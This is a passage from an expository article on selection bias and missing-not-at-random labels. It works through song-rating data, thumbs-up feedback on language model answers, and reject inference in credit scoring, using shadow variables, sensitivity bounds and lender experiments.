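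The five-number method assumes that a song's chance of being rated depends only on how many stars the listener would give it. Marlin and Zemel also let the chance vary from song to song, since a service may promote some songs more than others, and their predictions improved slightly. The songs in the Yahoo sample were chosen at random, but the listeners were volunteers, and the main analysis left out people who seldom rate anything, so the estimated chances may be too high for listeners in general.

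### Recent work on missing feedback

Much recent research concerns hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded factor, such as a friend's recommendation, affects both what people rate and how they rate it. Examples include Zhang and Sui's *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) and *PUID* (2026).

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, study ratings of language model answers instead of songs. Users can mark each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The paper assumes that dissatisfied users click more often, so selection would make the product look worse than it is, the opposite of its effect in the Yahoo data.

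They also explain why the clicks alone can't correct this. For each topic, the company sees only the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Those two counts depend on three unknowns: the share of good answers, which the company wants to know, the chance that a good answer gets a click, and the chance that a bad one does. Suppose 1,000 answers get 20 clicks of each kind. Perhaps 500 answers were good and users click on 4% of good and bad answers alike, or perhaps 800 were good and users click on 2.5% of good answers and 10% of bad ones.

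Morandi and Viswanathan tested this on a public dataset, using another model's scores as the truth and simulating the clicks. As they varied the strength of the selection, the plain average of the clicks was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped answers by topic, without outside information about response rates, were wrong by 22 to 33 points. Adding rough prior knowledge of how often users click on good and bad answers cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. That knowledge has the same role as Yahoo's random songs. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that an operator can get it from the feedback, but in the example above the clicks are 20 and 20 in both cases, so at least part of it must come from elsewhere.

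There is less evidence from real users. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) compared about 100,000 random conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot with 100,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model judged whether Copilot completed the task, and the completion rates for each kind of work were consistent between the two samples. This suggests that users do not rate mainly when a task fails. But a completed task may not satisfy the user, and the study did not examine which users give ratings. Its main analysis relies on the random conversations because selection among the rated ones could be strong.

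### A direct cause and an indirect one

Listeners know what they think of a song when they decide whether to rate it, so selection depends directly on the label. Loan applicants don't know whether they will default. They can act only on their prospects, such as a shaky job, which are merely correlated with the label, and this makes the selection considerably weaker. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical files. Half have good prospects, and 95% of them would repay, while 65% of the other half, who have poor prospects, would repay. If 80% of those with poor prospects take the loan but only 5% of those with good prospects do, prospects change the chance of a label 16-fold, about the same as the difference between five-star and one-star songs. Yet 35% of the people who would repay take the loan, compared with 71% of those who would default, so the selection ratio is only one half. A lender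 could also restore MAR by recording the applicants' prospects, whereas a music service would have to record the rating itself. But the service can get a missing label by playing someone a 30-second clip, while a lender has to make the loan and wait to see whether the borrower repays.

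## A German bank's rejected applicants: can the data reveal a violation?

The Yahoo researchers could measure selection because they had ratings of randomly chosen songs. Most lenders have no random sample of outcomes, and they cannot tell from records of their own decisions alone whether the labels are missing at random (MAR).

### Different populations, identical records

Suppose a lender ends up with 600 loans from 1,000 applicants with identical files, and 540 of the 600 borrowers repay. At least three different populations could have produced those numbers.

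| | Would repay | Would default | Good applicants with loans | Bad applicants with loans | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are MAR | 900 | 100 | 540 (60%) | 60 (60%) | 1 |
| The lender spots many bad risks | 800 | 200 | 540 (68%) | 60 (30%) | 2.25 |
| Only safe applicants go elsewhere | 940 | 60 | 540 (57%) | 60 (100%) | 0.57 |

In every row the lender sees 540 repaid loans, 60 defaults and 400 applicants with no outcome. With ten times as many applicants it would see ten times as many of each, but still could not tell the rows apart.

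The true repayment rate lies between 54%, if all 400 people without labels would have defaulted, and 94%, if all would have repaid. Feelders described this kind of interval, and economists call its ends Manski's bounds, after Charles Manski, who began developing the approach in 1989.

The same problem arises outside lending. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) show in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any model that assumes MNAR, a MAR model fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in their predictions for the missing outcomes, which nobody can check. In the table, the first row is the MAR counterpart of each of the others. Mohan and Pearl show that MAR can have testable consequences when two or more variables have gaps, but a lender's data have gaps in only one.

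Assuming a limit on the selection ratio narrows the interval. The odds of repayment among the 600 borrowers are 9 to 1, and the odds among all applicants are 9 divided by the ratio. If the ratio lies between 1/1.65 and 1.65, the true odds lie between 5.5 to 1 and 14.9 to 1, so between 85% and 94% of the applicants would repay. The upper end hardly moves, because even a true rate of 94% needs a ratio no lower than 0.57, which is close to the assumed minimum of 0.61. The lower end rises by 31 points, but that rise depends entirely on the assumed maximum of 1.65.

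### Shadow variables

To test MAR, then, an analyst needs information beyond the labels. Random assignment of defendants to judges supplies it for bail. A lender can look for it on its own application forms, in the form of a shadow variable. This is a recorded fact, W, that helps to predict repayment among people whose other facts are the same, but that plays no part in acceptance once we know those other facts and whether the person would repay:

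W ⟂ Z | Y, X, A

Here X means the recorded facts other than W.

Suppose W indicates whether an applicant has lived at the same address for five years. A lender ignores W and accepts 60% of the good applicants in a cell and 30% of the bad ones.

| | All applicants | Of whom long-term residents | Accepted | Of whom long-term residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 600 (75%) | 480 | 360 (75%) |
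| Would default | 200 | 50 (25%) | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 650 (65%) | 540 | 375 (69%) |

The lender knows everything in this table except the first two numbers in each of the top two rows. It can see that 75% of the borrowers who repaid were long-term residents, compared with 25% of those who defaulted. Because acceptance ignored W, the same percentages hold for all the good and bad applicants. The forms also show that 65% of all applicants were long-term residents. If s is the share of applicants who would repay, then

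0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.65,

which gives s = 80%, the right answer. Mohan and Pearl use the same calculation to recover the distribution of income when people with some incomes are less willing to report it.

The lender can now test MAR as well. If the labels were MAR, 89% of all applicants would repay, the same share as among borrowers, and 69% of applicants would be long-term residents. Only 65% of applicants are long-term residents, so the labels are not MAR.

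The estimate of s depends on both properties of W. Suppose 51% of good borrowers and 49% of bad ones were long-term residents, so that W barely predicts repayment. The equation becomes s = (share of long-term residents − 0.49) / 0.02, and an error of one percentage point in that share changes the estimate of s by 50 percentage points.

The other property, that W played no part in acceptance, cannot be tested with the data at hand, and neither can MAR. Suppose the lender accepts 60% of long-term residents and 50% of other applicants, and otherwise chooses at random. The labels are MAR, because W is on the form. But an analyst who used W as a shadow variable would estimate that 73% of applicants would repay, when 80% would, and would report a selection ratio of about 1.6, when it is 1 among applicants with the same W.

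### The bank's applications

Bücker, van Kampen and Krämer (2013), in *Reject inference in consumer credit scoring with nonignorable missing data*, used a shadow variable to study a German bank. The bank received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000 of them, using a scorecard built from 13 characteristics. Of the 4,000 borrowers, 169 defaulted. Without further assumptions, we can conclude only that between 39% and 98% of all applicants would have repaid.

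The researchers modelled the log odds of acceptance as a weighted sum of the outcome Y and every recorded characteristic except the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address, which they chose as their shadow variable. Under MAR, the weight on Y would be zero.

The weight on Y was 6.845, with a standard error of 2.987, significantly different from zero at the 5% level. Taken literally, a good applicant had e^6.845, or about 939, times the odds of acceptance of a bad applicant with the same file. Accepted applicants' odds of repayment would also be 939 times those of refused applicants with the same file. So if 96% of the accepted applicants with a certain file repaid, as in the data as a whole, only about 2% of the refused ones would have.

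Bücker and his co-authors concluded that banks should not ignore refused customers when they build scorecards, and reported that their method forecast defaults better than the standard one. Bücker, Krämer and Arnold (2012), in *A Hausman test for non-ignorability*, had already turned the idea into a formal test of MAR. The test compares the ordinary estimate, which requires MAR, with one that remains valid when MAR fails. A large difference is evidence of a violation. The test works only if the analyst has a real shadow variable, so it does not contradict Molenberghs and colleagues.

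### Months at the current address

Thirteen years later, Bücker (2026), one of the original researchers, returned to the data in *The price of a weak shadow variable*. He first reproduced 40 of the 41 published coefficients to three decimal places. He also found two errors in the original data preparation, neither of which changed the conclusions. One had recorded 402 rejected applicants as having a working duration of 558 months instead of 9.

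He then tested whether months at the current address predicted repayment. Adding it to a model of repayment among accepted applicants improved the fit by a chi-squared of 0.33. A common rule of thumb for this kind of method is an improvement of at least 10, and adding a column of random numbers would improve the fit by more than 0.45 half the time.

In 2013 the researchers picked this characteristic because it was the least significant predictor of acceptance (p = 0.939). A shadow variable must play no direct part in acceptance, but if MAR fails, it is still related to acceptance, because it predicts repayment and repayment is related to acceptance. Choosing the characteristic with the weakest link to acceptance therefore tends to select one that predicts repayment poorly.

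With such a weak variable, the standard error of 2.987 is a poor guide to the uncertainty. Bücker recalculated the range of weights compatible with the data, at several levels of confidence:

| Confidence level | Weight on Y | Odds of acceptance, good applicant compared with bad |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.82 to 12.10 | 6 to 180,000 times |
| 95% | 0.46 to 13.35 | 1.6 to 630,000 times |
| 99% | anything below 16.46 | no lower limit |

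For refused applicants whose accepted counterparts repay at 96%, the 95% interval for the repayment rate runs from below 0.01% to 93%. The 99% interval for the weight includes zero, which would mean that labels are missing at random (MAR), and every negative value, which would mean that the bank favoured bad risks. This interval has no lower limit because the test statistic levels off at 6.26 as the weight becomes more negative, and ruling out a value at the 99% level takes 6.63.

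The 90% and 95% ranges still exclude MAR, so Bücker says the old conclusion still holds at these levels. He also warns that he has not established how often such ranges contain the true value when the shadow variable is weak. In his simulations with the weakest variables, the usual 95% interval contained the true weight only 89% to 92% of the time. A more robust method achieved the intended 95%, but at most 7% of its intervals were bounded on both sides. The 2013 result is best read, cautiously, as a hint that the bank knew more than the file recorded, with no useful information about how much more.

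### The other twelve characteristics

Bücker examined all 13 characteristics, including months at the current address, and found none that predicted repayment strongly without also being linked to acceptance. Four had no significant link to acceptance, but the best predictor of repayment among them had a chi-squared of only 3.0 per degree of freedom, below the standard of 10. Only the credit-bureau score passed that standard, at 16.8, but it was among the three characteristics most closely linked to acceptance.

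The result was the same for a much larger dataset of 1,839,397 applications to LendingClub in 2014, of which the platform funded 223,102. All six characteristics that Bücker tested were significantly linked to acceptance. The credit score, the best predictor of repayment, was about five times as important for acceptance as for repayment. The lowest score among funded loans was 662, and two-thirds of declined applications scored below that.

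The German bank also had an overlap problem. It accepted 63.4% of applications from existing customers but only 6.5% of the 3,872 from new customers, or roughly 250. Even if the labels were MAR, reweighting would have to count one accepted applicant as 307 people. At the published estimate of the weight on Y, the weighted sample is as informative as 154 equally weighted applications. Analysing only the existing customers reduces the largest weight to 50 but leaves out the new customers, whose repayment the bank knows least about.

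### Why a useful characteristic is never spare

Bücker proves that the search had to fail if the bank made good use of the recorded characteristics. The theorem holds if the bank's scorecard is the best of its type for predicting repayment, such as the best weighted sum of those characteristics, a higher score always gives a better chance of acceptance, and anything else affecting the decision is noise.

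If two applicants differ only in how long they have lived at their current address and the scorecard gives them different scores, they have different chances of acceptance. Months at the address then affects acceptance, so it cannot be a shadow variable. If the scorecard gives every such pair the same score, the best scorecard does not use the characteristic, which means the characteristic does not improve predictions from that type of scorecard. It then fails the requirement that a shadow variable must predict repayment. The same reasoning rules out any other characteristic that is useful to the scorecard.

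The theorem as stated applies only when acceptance depends on nothing but recorded facts and noise, so it covers only banks whose labels are MAR. These banks would not need a shadow variable. But the argument also works for a bank whose loan officers have private information. Suppose an officer's impression depends on whether the applicant would repay, but not otherwise on what the form says. Then a higher score still improves the chance of acceptance among both good and bad applicants. A characteristic that changes the score changes the chance of acceptance in both groups, so it cannot be a shadow variable.

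Bücker looks for exceptions where the assumptions about the scorecard fail.

- **The formula may be too simple.** If applicants in middle age repay best, a scorecard that can only add or subtract points for each year of age may give age no weight. An applicant's distance from middle age would then predict repayment and have no effect on acceptance. In a simulation of this kind, the squared value of a characteristic was a strong predictor of repayment and had almost no link to acceptance.
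- **The scorecard may predict something else.** A bank might score applicants on default within a year, while the analyst cares about the full term of the loan.
- **The scorecard may be out of date.** It might have been the best one for an earlier group of borrowers but miss a pattern among today's applicants.

A characteristic that the scorecard uses badly does not help much. In another simulation, Bücker gradually reduced how much of a characteristic's effect on repayment the scorecard could capture. The characteristic's link to repayment stayed about 1.3 times as strong as its link to acceptance until the scorecard could capture none of the relevant effect, at which point the ratio jumped to 285 and higher.

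Finding such a pattern is also circular. To see that the scorecard misses a curve in the relation between age and repayment, the analyst must already know how age affects repayment among all applicants, which the shadow variable was supposed to help estimate. Bücker thinks it more promising to drop the shadow variable and, as Maity does, assume a particular form for the gap in log odds between labelled and unlabelled people. This assumption is also untestable, but it does not depend on an oversight by the lender.

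### Non-random "by construction"?

A bank can decline the applicants it thinks most likely to default and still have labels that are MAR. If it refuses everyone with a low score computed from 13 recorded characteristics, its labels are MAR given those characteristics, as they are for Feelders's lender with a cut-off. Bücker is therefore wrong to infer from the German bank's refusal of such applicants that its missing labels are "nonignorable by construction", meaning that they must be MNAR.

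The labels are MNAR only if something related to repayment but missing from the file influenced who got a loan. Loan officers may have overridden the score because of something they noticed. The bank may have considered how its existing customers ran their accounts without recording this among the 13 characteristics. Applicants could also have caused the violation by taking offers from other lenders, but Bücker's data cannot show this because they divide applications only into accepted and rejected.

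Such selection is plausible, and the estimate of 6.845 would be evidence for it if the shadow variable were a good one. But whether it happened at this bank depends on what staff and customers did, which we can't determine from how the bank built its scorecard.

### Which coefficients keep their sign

*An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out that reject inference under MNAR rests entirely on expert judgement, and recommends caution. Sensitivity analysis makes that judgement explicit. The analyst states how far the data might depart from MAR, then works out which conclusions hold for any departure within that limit.

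Bücker did this for the 5,908 existing customers. He limited the selection ratio so that a good applicant could be at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same file. With this limit, each applicant's repayment probability becomes an interval, like the 85% to 94% interval for the cell of 1,000 people.

To find the lowest value a scorecard coefficient could take, the analyst chooses the probability within each applicant's interval that makes the coefficient as low as possible, then refits the scorecard. The analyst finds the highest value the same way, choosing probabilities that make the coefficient as high as possible. The coefficient on self-employment, for example, is lowest if the self-employed would repay as rarely as the limit allows and everyone else as often as it allows. With several characteristics in the model, a computer has to search for the combination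 of probabilities that gives the lowest or highest coefficient.

Bücker looked at nine coefficients that were statistically significant when he fitted the scorecard to accepted customers alone. The table shows six of them. A negative coefficient means a lower chance of repaying.

| Characteristic | Coefficient under MAR | Range with a ratio of up to 1.65 | Same range with 95% confidence | Ratio at which the 95% range reaches zero |
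|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest credit-bureau class (P) | −4.05 | −5.31 to −2.78 | −6.88 to −1.70 | above 1.65 |
| Self-employed | −2.28 | −3.83 to −0.68 | −5.19 to 0.70 | 1.35 |
| Skilled worker | −1.67 | −2.83 to −0.47 | −4.12 to 0.76 | 1.22 |
| Credit-bureau classes F–J | −0.83 | −1.75 to 0.12 | −2.42 to 0.65 | 1.16 |
| Salaried employee | −1.21 | −2.18 to −0.19 | −3.36 to 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Age | −0.03 | −0.08 to 0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 | 1 |

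Ignoring sampling error, five of the nine coefficients keep their sign however the bank selected within the limit. When sampling error is included, only one does so with 95% confidence. Customers in the lowest credit-bureau class are worse risks than those in the comparison class, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. Even ignoring sampling error, their odds of repaying could be anywhere from 16 to 200 times lower.

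Much of the uncertainty exists even under MAR. Three of the nine coefficients, including the one for age, are no longer significant at a ratio of 1, because Bücker estimates the model for all 5,908 applicants and the data contain less information about refused applicants than about accepted ones. The standard errors are up to 1.87 times those of the ordinary scorecard. Bücker says he has checked his confidence ranges only in a simulation, so the ranges without sampling error are more reliable.

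The limit of 1.65 is not especially wide, since it excludes selection ratios below 1/1.65, or 0.61. In the earlier example, the lender that lost half its good applicants to a better-informed rival had a ratio of 0.56, which is outside the limit. A bank with strong competitors would have to allow for a wider range of ratios, and could be sure of even less.

### Limits on fairness and worst-case losses

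The same approach works for fairness measures. Suppose a model approves everyone in two groups, each with 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 borrowed and 540 repaid. The model seems to satisfy predictive parity, which means the people it approves repay at the same rate in both groups. But if each group's selection ratio can be anywhere from 1/1.65 to 1.65, each group's repayment rate could be anywhere from 85% to 94%, and the gap between them could be as large as 9 points in either direction. The model does satisfy demographic parity, which requires only that it approve the same share of each group and so doesn't depend on the missing outcomes.

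Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, found the same pattern in 14 datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. They considered bias from selection, from outcomes that poorly measure what the analyst cares about, and from policies, such as interest rates, that affect the outcome. For each fairness measure, an algorithm searched for the highest and lowest values compatible with the data and a stated amount of bias. Demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile. Even small biases could make some measures uninformative. Selection was a problem in 85% of the datasets.

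They also note that an analyst must decide which population the measure should describe. Women may avoid applying to a firm with a history of discriminating against them. Such a firm could treat its applicants fairly, and look fair on any measure calculated from them, because the women it would once have turned away no longer apply.

*Hidden Tails* studies a different quantity, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5% of a model's errors. Suppose a quarter of a population has labels, and half of those people repaid. One model predicts that everybody will repay, and another that nobody will. Both make the same number of errors on the labelled people. But if everyone without a label would repay, the average error in the worst half of cases is 25% for the first model and 100% for the second. If they would all default, the figures are reversed. Even with unlimited data of the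 same kind, we could not tell which model is safer.

The paper derives the exact range of worst-case losses under a stated limit. Like Maity's measure, this limit applies to the ratio between the odds of the outcome among people without labels and the odds among labelled people, not to the selection ratio. In the cell with 540 repaid loans out of 600, limiting the selection ratio to 1.65 gives a repayment rate of 85% to 94%, while limiting the odds ratio to 1.65 gives 88% to 91%.

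*Hidden Tails* also shows how to choose which missing outcomes to look for. It ranks them by how uncertain the limit leaves each outcome and how much the model's loss depends on it, relative to the cost of finding out. In a test on loans with known repayments, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The method requires outcomes that exist but are missing from the analyst's data. A lender might find credit-bureau records for applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but applicants whom every lender refused have no repayment record.

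## Lenders that granted loans they would have refused

A lender can learn directly how applicants it would normally refuse repay by lending to some of them. Few lenders do this, because many of the loans go bad. But two lenders have let researchers see the results, so researchers can check the credit industry's methods of reject inference against outcomes that are normally missing.

### Two lenders with the missing outcomes

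Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, used records from a credit provider that occasionally accepted almost everyone who applied, and absorbed the losses, to get complete data. The records, which they had first analysed with Thomas in 2003, cover 12,208 applicants and show whom the provider would normally have refused. An account counted as bad if the provider passed it to debt recovery within 12 months.

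The usual policy would have accepted about two-thirds of the applicants, and nearly 30% of those turned out bad. Since 4,226 of all the applicants turned out bad, the rate among the third that the provider usually refused must have been about 45%. By accepting everyone to get complete records, the provider therefore took on roughly 1,800 extra bad accounts.

Banasik and Crook compared a model trained on all the applicants with one trained only on those the usual policy would have accepted. The two predicted repayment equally well for the whole group, so selection did not measurably harm this lender's model. They suggest this is probably because the usual policy accepted enough bad risks for a model to learn to recognize them.

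To see what happens at a stricter lender, they had to simulate one. They fitted an acceptance rule to the 2,540 Scottish applicants, used it to score the 9,668 English and Welsh applicants, and split the latter into five equal bands by score. In the top band 89% repaid, compared with 45% in the bottom band. A lender that accepts only the top band sees 1,289 of the 6,446 outcomes in the training data.

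*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a fintech company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo approved in the usual way. Monedo had usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the applications approved at random came from the same kind of applicant, between 73% and 84% of the loans it usually refused would have gone bad.

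We can roughly estimate what such a lottery costs from the loan terms that Kozodoi and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper. The average loan is $375 at 17.33% interest, and we can suppose the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. A good loan then earns $65 and a bad one loses $155, so 1,967 loans with a 66% bad rate would lose about $158,000. Monedo's actual terms may have been different.

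For that price, a lender learns the overall bad rate to within about two percentage points. The lottery loans provide too little data to train a model on Monedo's 2,409 recorded features, and Kozodoi and colleagues used them only for testing. In *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (2021), Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, researchers at French banks and universities, call a group that gets loans without screening "theoretically perfect". But they think the losses on a group large enough to build a scorecard would exceed what a bank would pay for a slightly better scorecard.

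*Active Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2021) suggests a cheaper design, in which the lender funds the risky applicants whose outcomes should improve the model most. If the choice depends only on recorded facts, the labels stay MAR. But the lender learns nothing about the kinds of applicants the algorithm never picks.

### Methods that need no extra loans

Most lenders have to rely on the application forms of the people they refused. Suppose a lender refused 100 people in a cell where a model trained on borrowers predicts that 60% would repay. The table shows how the common methods treat these 100 people.

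| Method | What it does with the 100 refused applicants | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers only | Leaves them out | MAR, and a model that can represent the true relation |
| Fuzzy augmentation | Adds 60 good cases and 40 bad ones | The same, because the result is identical |
| Reclassification | Adds 100 good cases | Everyone has the likeliest outcome |
| Parcelling | Adds, say, 54 good cases and 46 bad ones | Refused applicants are riskier than borrowers with the same score, by a factor the lender chooses |
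| Reweighting | Leaves them out, but gives similar borrowers more weight | MAR and overlap |
| Heckman's model | Uses the refusals to estimate acceptance and repayment together | Unrecorded influences follow a normal distribution |

Ehrhardt and colleagues worked out the hidden assumptions of all these methods except Heckman's. Fuzzy augmentation does not change a logistic regression, because the added cases agree exactly with the model's existing predictions. Reclassification makes the model worse. It turns a 60% chance into a certainty, so the retrained model gives scores that are too close to 0 and 1.

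Parcelling is meant for labels that are missing not at random (MNAR). Crédit Agricole, the bank where Ehrhardt works, commonly raises the predicted default rate of refused applicants by 15%, for example from 40% to 46%. No data on borrowers can show whether 15% is right, or even whether the rate should be raised rather than lowered. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that a person without a loan may have had a better offer elsewhere, and that staff sometimes approve applicants with low scores who have shown them proof that they are a good risk.

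Reweighting helps only when the model is too simple, like the straight line fitted to three income bands. It also requires overlap, meaning that some applicants of every type must have received loans. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that this fails for jobless people, because lenders never lend to them.

James Heckman published his model in 1979 for outcomes such as wages, and Meng and Schmidt adapted it to yes-or-no outcomes in 1985. It has one equation for whether the lender accepts an applicant and another for whether the applicant repays. Each equation has an error term for factors missing from the applicant's file. If a loan officer has a private impression that predicts repayment, the two error terms are correlated. The model estimates this correlation from the data and uses it to correct the repayment equation.

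Banasik and Crook explain that this method can't work if the lender followed its score exactly, because the acceptance equation then has no error term to correlate with the one in the repayment equation. It also relies on recorded variables that appear in the acceptance equation but not in the repayment equation, which is the reverse of a shadow variable.

### How the corrections fared against true outcomes

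The table shows each method's ranking ability, the chance that the model rates a random good applicant above a random bad one. Both tests included applicants the lender would normally have refused as well as those it would have accepted. For Monedo, the last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender approves only the safest 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Method | Ranking, Banasik and Crook's strict lender | Ranking, Monedo | Bad loans, Monedo |
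|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers only | 78.2% | 79.8% | 23.9% |
| Reweighting | 73.6% | 80.4% | 23.5% |
| Heckman-type model for yes-or-no outcomes | 78.4% | 74.4% | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman model with decision trees | – | 80.3% | 23.8% |
| Parcelling | – | 80.4% | 24.0% |
| Labelling refused applicants by a score cut-off | – | 80.3% | 24.6% |
| Labelling all refused applicants as bad | – | 66.8% | 31.4% |
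| Bias-aware self-learning | – | 81.7% | 22.1% |
| Training on everyone's true outcomes | 80.5% | – | – |

Reweighting failed badly at the strict lender because the accepted and refused applicants did not overlap. The invented rule was a cut-off on recorded characteristics, so it accepted all applicants of some kinds and none of others. The model that produced the weights used a coarser version of the same characteristics, so it gave some accepted applicants a low estimated chance of acceptance. As a result, 167 accepted applicants had to represent 5,157 people, and the 37 with the lowest estimated chances counted 125 times each. The 167 were also unrepresentative, since 90% of them repaid, compared with 61% of the people the strict lender refused.

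The Heckman-type model estimated almost no correlation between its two error terms at the strict lender (−0.03), so it left the ranking as it was. The invented lender had no loan officer with private impressions, so this test can't show how well the model would correct for them.

Kozodoi and colleagues' own method, bias-aware self-learning, sets aside the refused applicants who differ most from borrowers, because the model's predictions for them are least reliable, and those who differ least, because they add little new information. A simple logistic regression then labels a few of the rest, limited to those with extreme scores, and the method adds more bad cases than good ones to the training data. It then trains a stronger model on the enlarged data and repeats the process until performance stops improving.

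The method reduced the bad rate by a statistically significant 1.8 points, but Kozodoi and colleagues still describe reject inference as a hard problem with modest potential. Ehrhardt and colleagues had objected that an earlier version was tested on outcomes the researchers had inferred themselves. The lottery addresses that objection for one lender because it provides observed outcomes.

Ehrhardt and colleagues compared methods on three Crédit Agricole portfolios of about 200,000, 30,000 and 30,000 loans. They imitated a stricter bank by hiding the outcomes of the borrowers with the lowest scores. No method was consistently better than using only the remaining borrowers, and the ranking of methods changed with the portfolio and the share of hidden outcomes. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a field still divided between those who attribute any gain to chance and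 those who see moderate improvements.

### Measuring the model matters more than retraining it

Selection did much more damage when Kozodoi and colleagues evaluated a model. On Monedo's usual borrowers, the estimate of a model's ranking ability was off by about 12 percentage points. Reweighting did not improve the estimate, which was then off by 13 points.

Their alternative, Bayesian evaluation, was off by about 1 point. For each refused applicant, the lender takes the default probability from its existing score, say 70%, and randomly draws an outcome with a 70% chance of default. It then measures the model's performance on borrowers and refused applicants together, repeats both steps many times, and averages the results. The method's accuracy depends on the existing score, which itself came from selected data, but in simulations even a very inaccurate score gave better estimates than leaving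 refused applicants out.

In Banasik and Crook's study, the model trained on the top band classified 70.2% of all test applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for the model trained on everyone. Moving the first model's cut-off to suit the whole population raised its accuracy to 72.6%, so about two-thirds of the loss came from choosing the cut-off on an unrepresentative group.

Kozodoi and colleagues also estimated how much a lender would gain by using better measurement to choose what share of applicants to accept. They report about 8% more profit, or $29.27 a loan, compared with $2.97 a loan from better training. The 8% is hard to interpret. It seems to be a return on the money lent and not a percentage increase in profit, since $29.27 is about 8% of the assumed $375 loan, but that is higher than the 5.67 cents per dollar lent that they give as the largest gain. Both per-loan estimates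 depend on assumed loan sizes and interest rates, so the finding that measurement is worth more than retraining is more reliable than either figure.

### Does anyone need reject inference under MAR?

Chen and Åstebro (2003), in *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference*, argue that lenders do not need reject inference when labels are missing at random, because a model trained on borrowers alone gives unbiased estimates. But Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender whose decisions depended only on features the model could use. The model trained on borrowers alone chose loans with a bad rate six points higher than those chosen by a model trained on everyone's outcomes.

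The two sides partly use different definitions. Chen and Åstebro (2005), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach for Reject Inference*, say that selection by a credit score and a cut-off is not always MAR. Their extreme example is a perfect score, where every accepted applicant is good and every refused one is bad. But the labels in that example are MAR, as with Feelders's cut-off, and the lender's difficulty is a lack of overlap. Chen and Åstebro therefore think reject inference is needed in the situation that Kozodoi and colleagues simulated, though they call it MNAR.

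Researchers disagree about why selection makes a model worse when the lending decision uses only recorded facts. The cause could be a lack of overlap between accepted and refused applicants, the form of the model, or the small number of borrowers.

The error depends on both overlap and the form of the model. In the simulation, one feature had no borrowers with values between −3 and 1, where most applicants were. Kozodoi and colleagues used boosted decision trees, which divide people into groups and can't continue a trend beyond the borrowers in their training data. Suppose the repayment rate is 90% at a score of 9, 80% at 8 and 70% at 7, and keeps falling 10 points with each step down. The lender accepts only scores of 7 or more. A tree predicts 70% for an applicant with a score of 3, the same as for the lowest-scoring borrowers, when the true rate is 30%. A straight-line model would correctly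 predict 30%, but only because the true relation is straight in this example.

Ehrhardt and colleagues simulated data for which logistic regression was the correct model, then hid the outcomes of applicants below a cut-off, so the labels were MAR without overlap. Training on borrowers only did as well as any correction to the logistic regression, and clearly better than reweighting or parcelling when the cut-off was high. When they changed the data so that logistic regression was the wrong model, it did worse than a model of the right form, and the corrections did not help.

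Small samples explain less of the harm in Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation. The model trained only on borrowers kept improving as loans accumulated over 500 rounds. The model trained on all applicants stopped improving after about 100 rounds but stayed ahead, so adding more borrowers of the same kind did not close the gap. For real lenders, sample size is harder to rule out. Banasik and Crook's strict lender had a narrower range of borrowers, but it also had a fifth as many outcomes and only 139 bad accounts. Nobody has separated the effect of the narrower range from that of the smaller sample by training a model on 1,289 applicants drawn from all five bands.

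In a second simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues let a hidden feature override a growing share of the lender's decisions. The loss was more than five points whether the feature overrode none of the decisions or all of them, which suggests that the harm had little to do with MNAR. The Heckman model did better than bias-aware self-learning only when the feature overrode more than about a fifth of decisions, and it performed very badly when the labels were MAR.

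Chen and Åstebro are right that MAR is enough if the model has the right form or the lender has borrowers of every kind. Many lenders have neither. *Hidden Tails* counts 180,903 applications with a credit score below 660 in LendingClub's 2012 records, 46% of the total, and none led to a loan.

Chen and Åstebro's tests show that a correction can also make results worse. They used two US government surveys of small businesses, which record whether each firm fell behind on its debts, and hid the outcomes of firms that a credit score would refuse. In the 1993 survey, with 38.5% of firms refused, their method reduced the bad rate among accepted firms from 15.4% to 14.6%, close to the 14.2% of a model trained on everyone. In the 1998 survey, with a third refused, it raised the rate from 12.6% to 13.0%. The score came from the 1993 data and ranked the 1998 firms less well, so its refusals were closer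 to random and left less bias to correct.

### When lenders retrain

A lender usually retrains its model periodically on the loans that earlier versions approved. In *The Illusion of Improvement*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) tested several reject inference methods over repeated cycles of this retraining. Accuracy, the share of people the model classifies correctly, rose, while recall, the share of defaulters it screens out, collapsed.

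Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants would repay and 100 would default. A model that refuses 50 of the defaulters and 80 of the good applicants classifies 870 people correctly, so its accuracy is 87% and its recall for defaulters is 50%. A model that approves everyone has an accuracy of 90% and a recall of zero, so a lender that compared only accuracy would choose it.

Retraining can push a model this way because each round of refusals removes defaulters from the next round's data. Reclassification, which fills in missing labels with the model's own predictions, may make the problem worse. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that when defaults are rare, it records most or all refused applicants as good.

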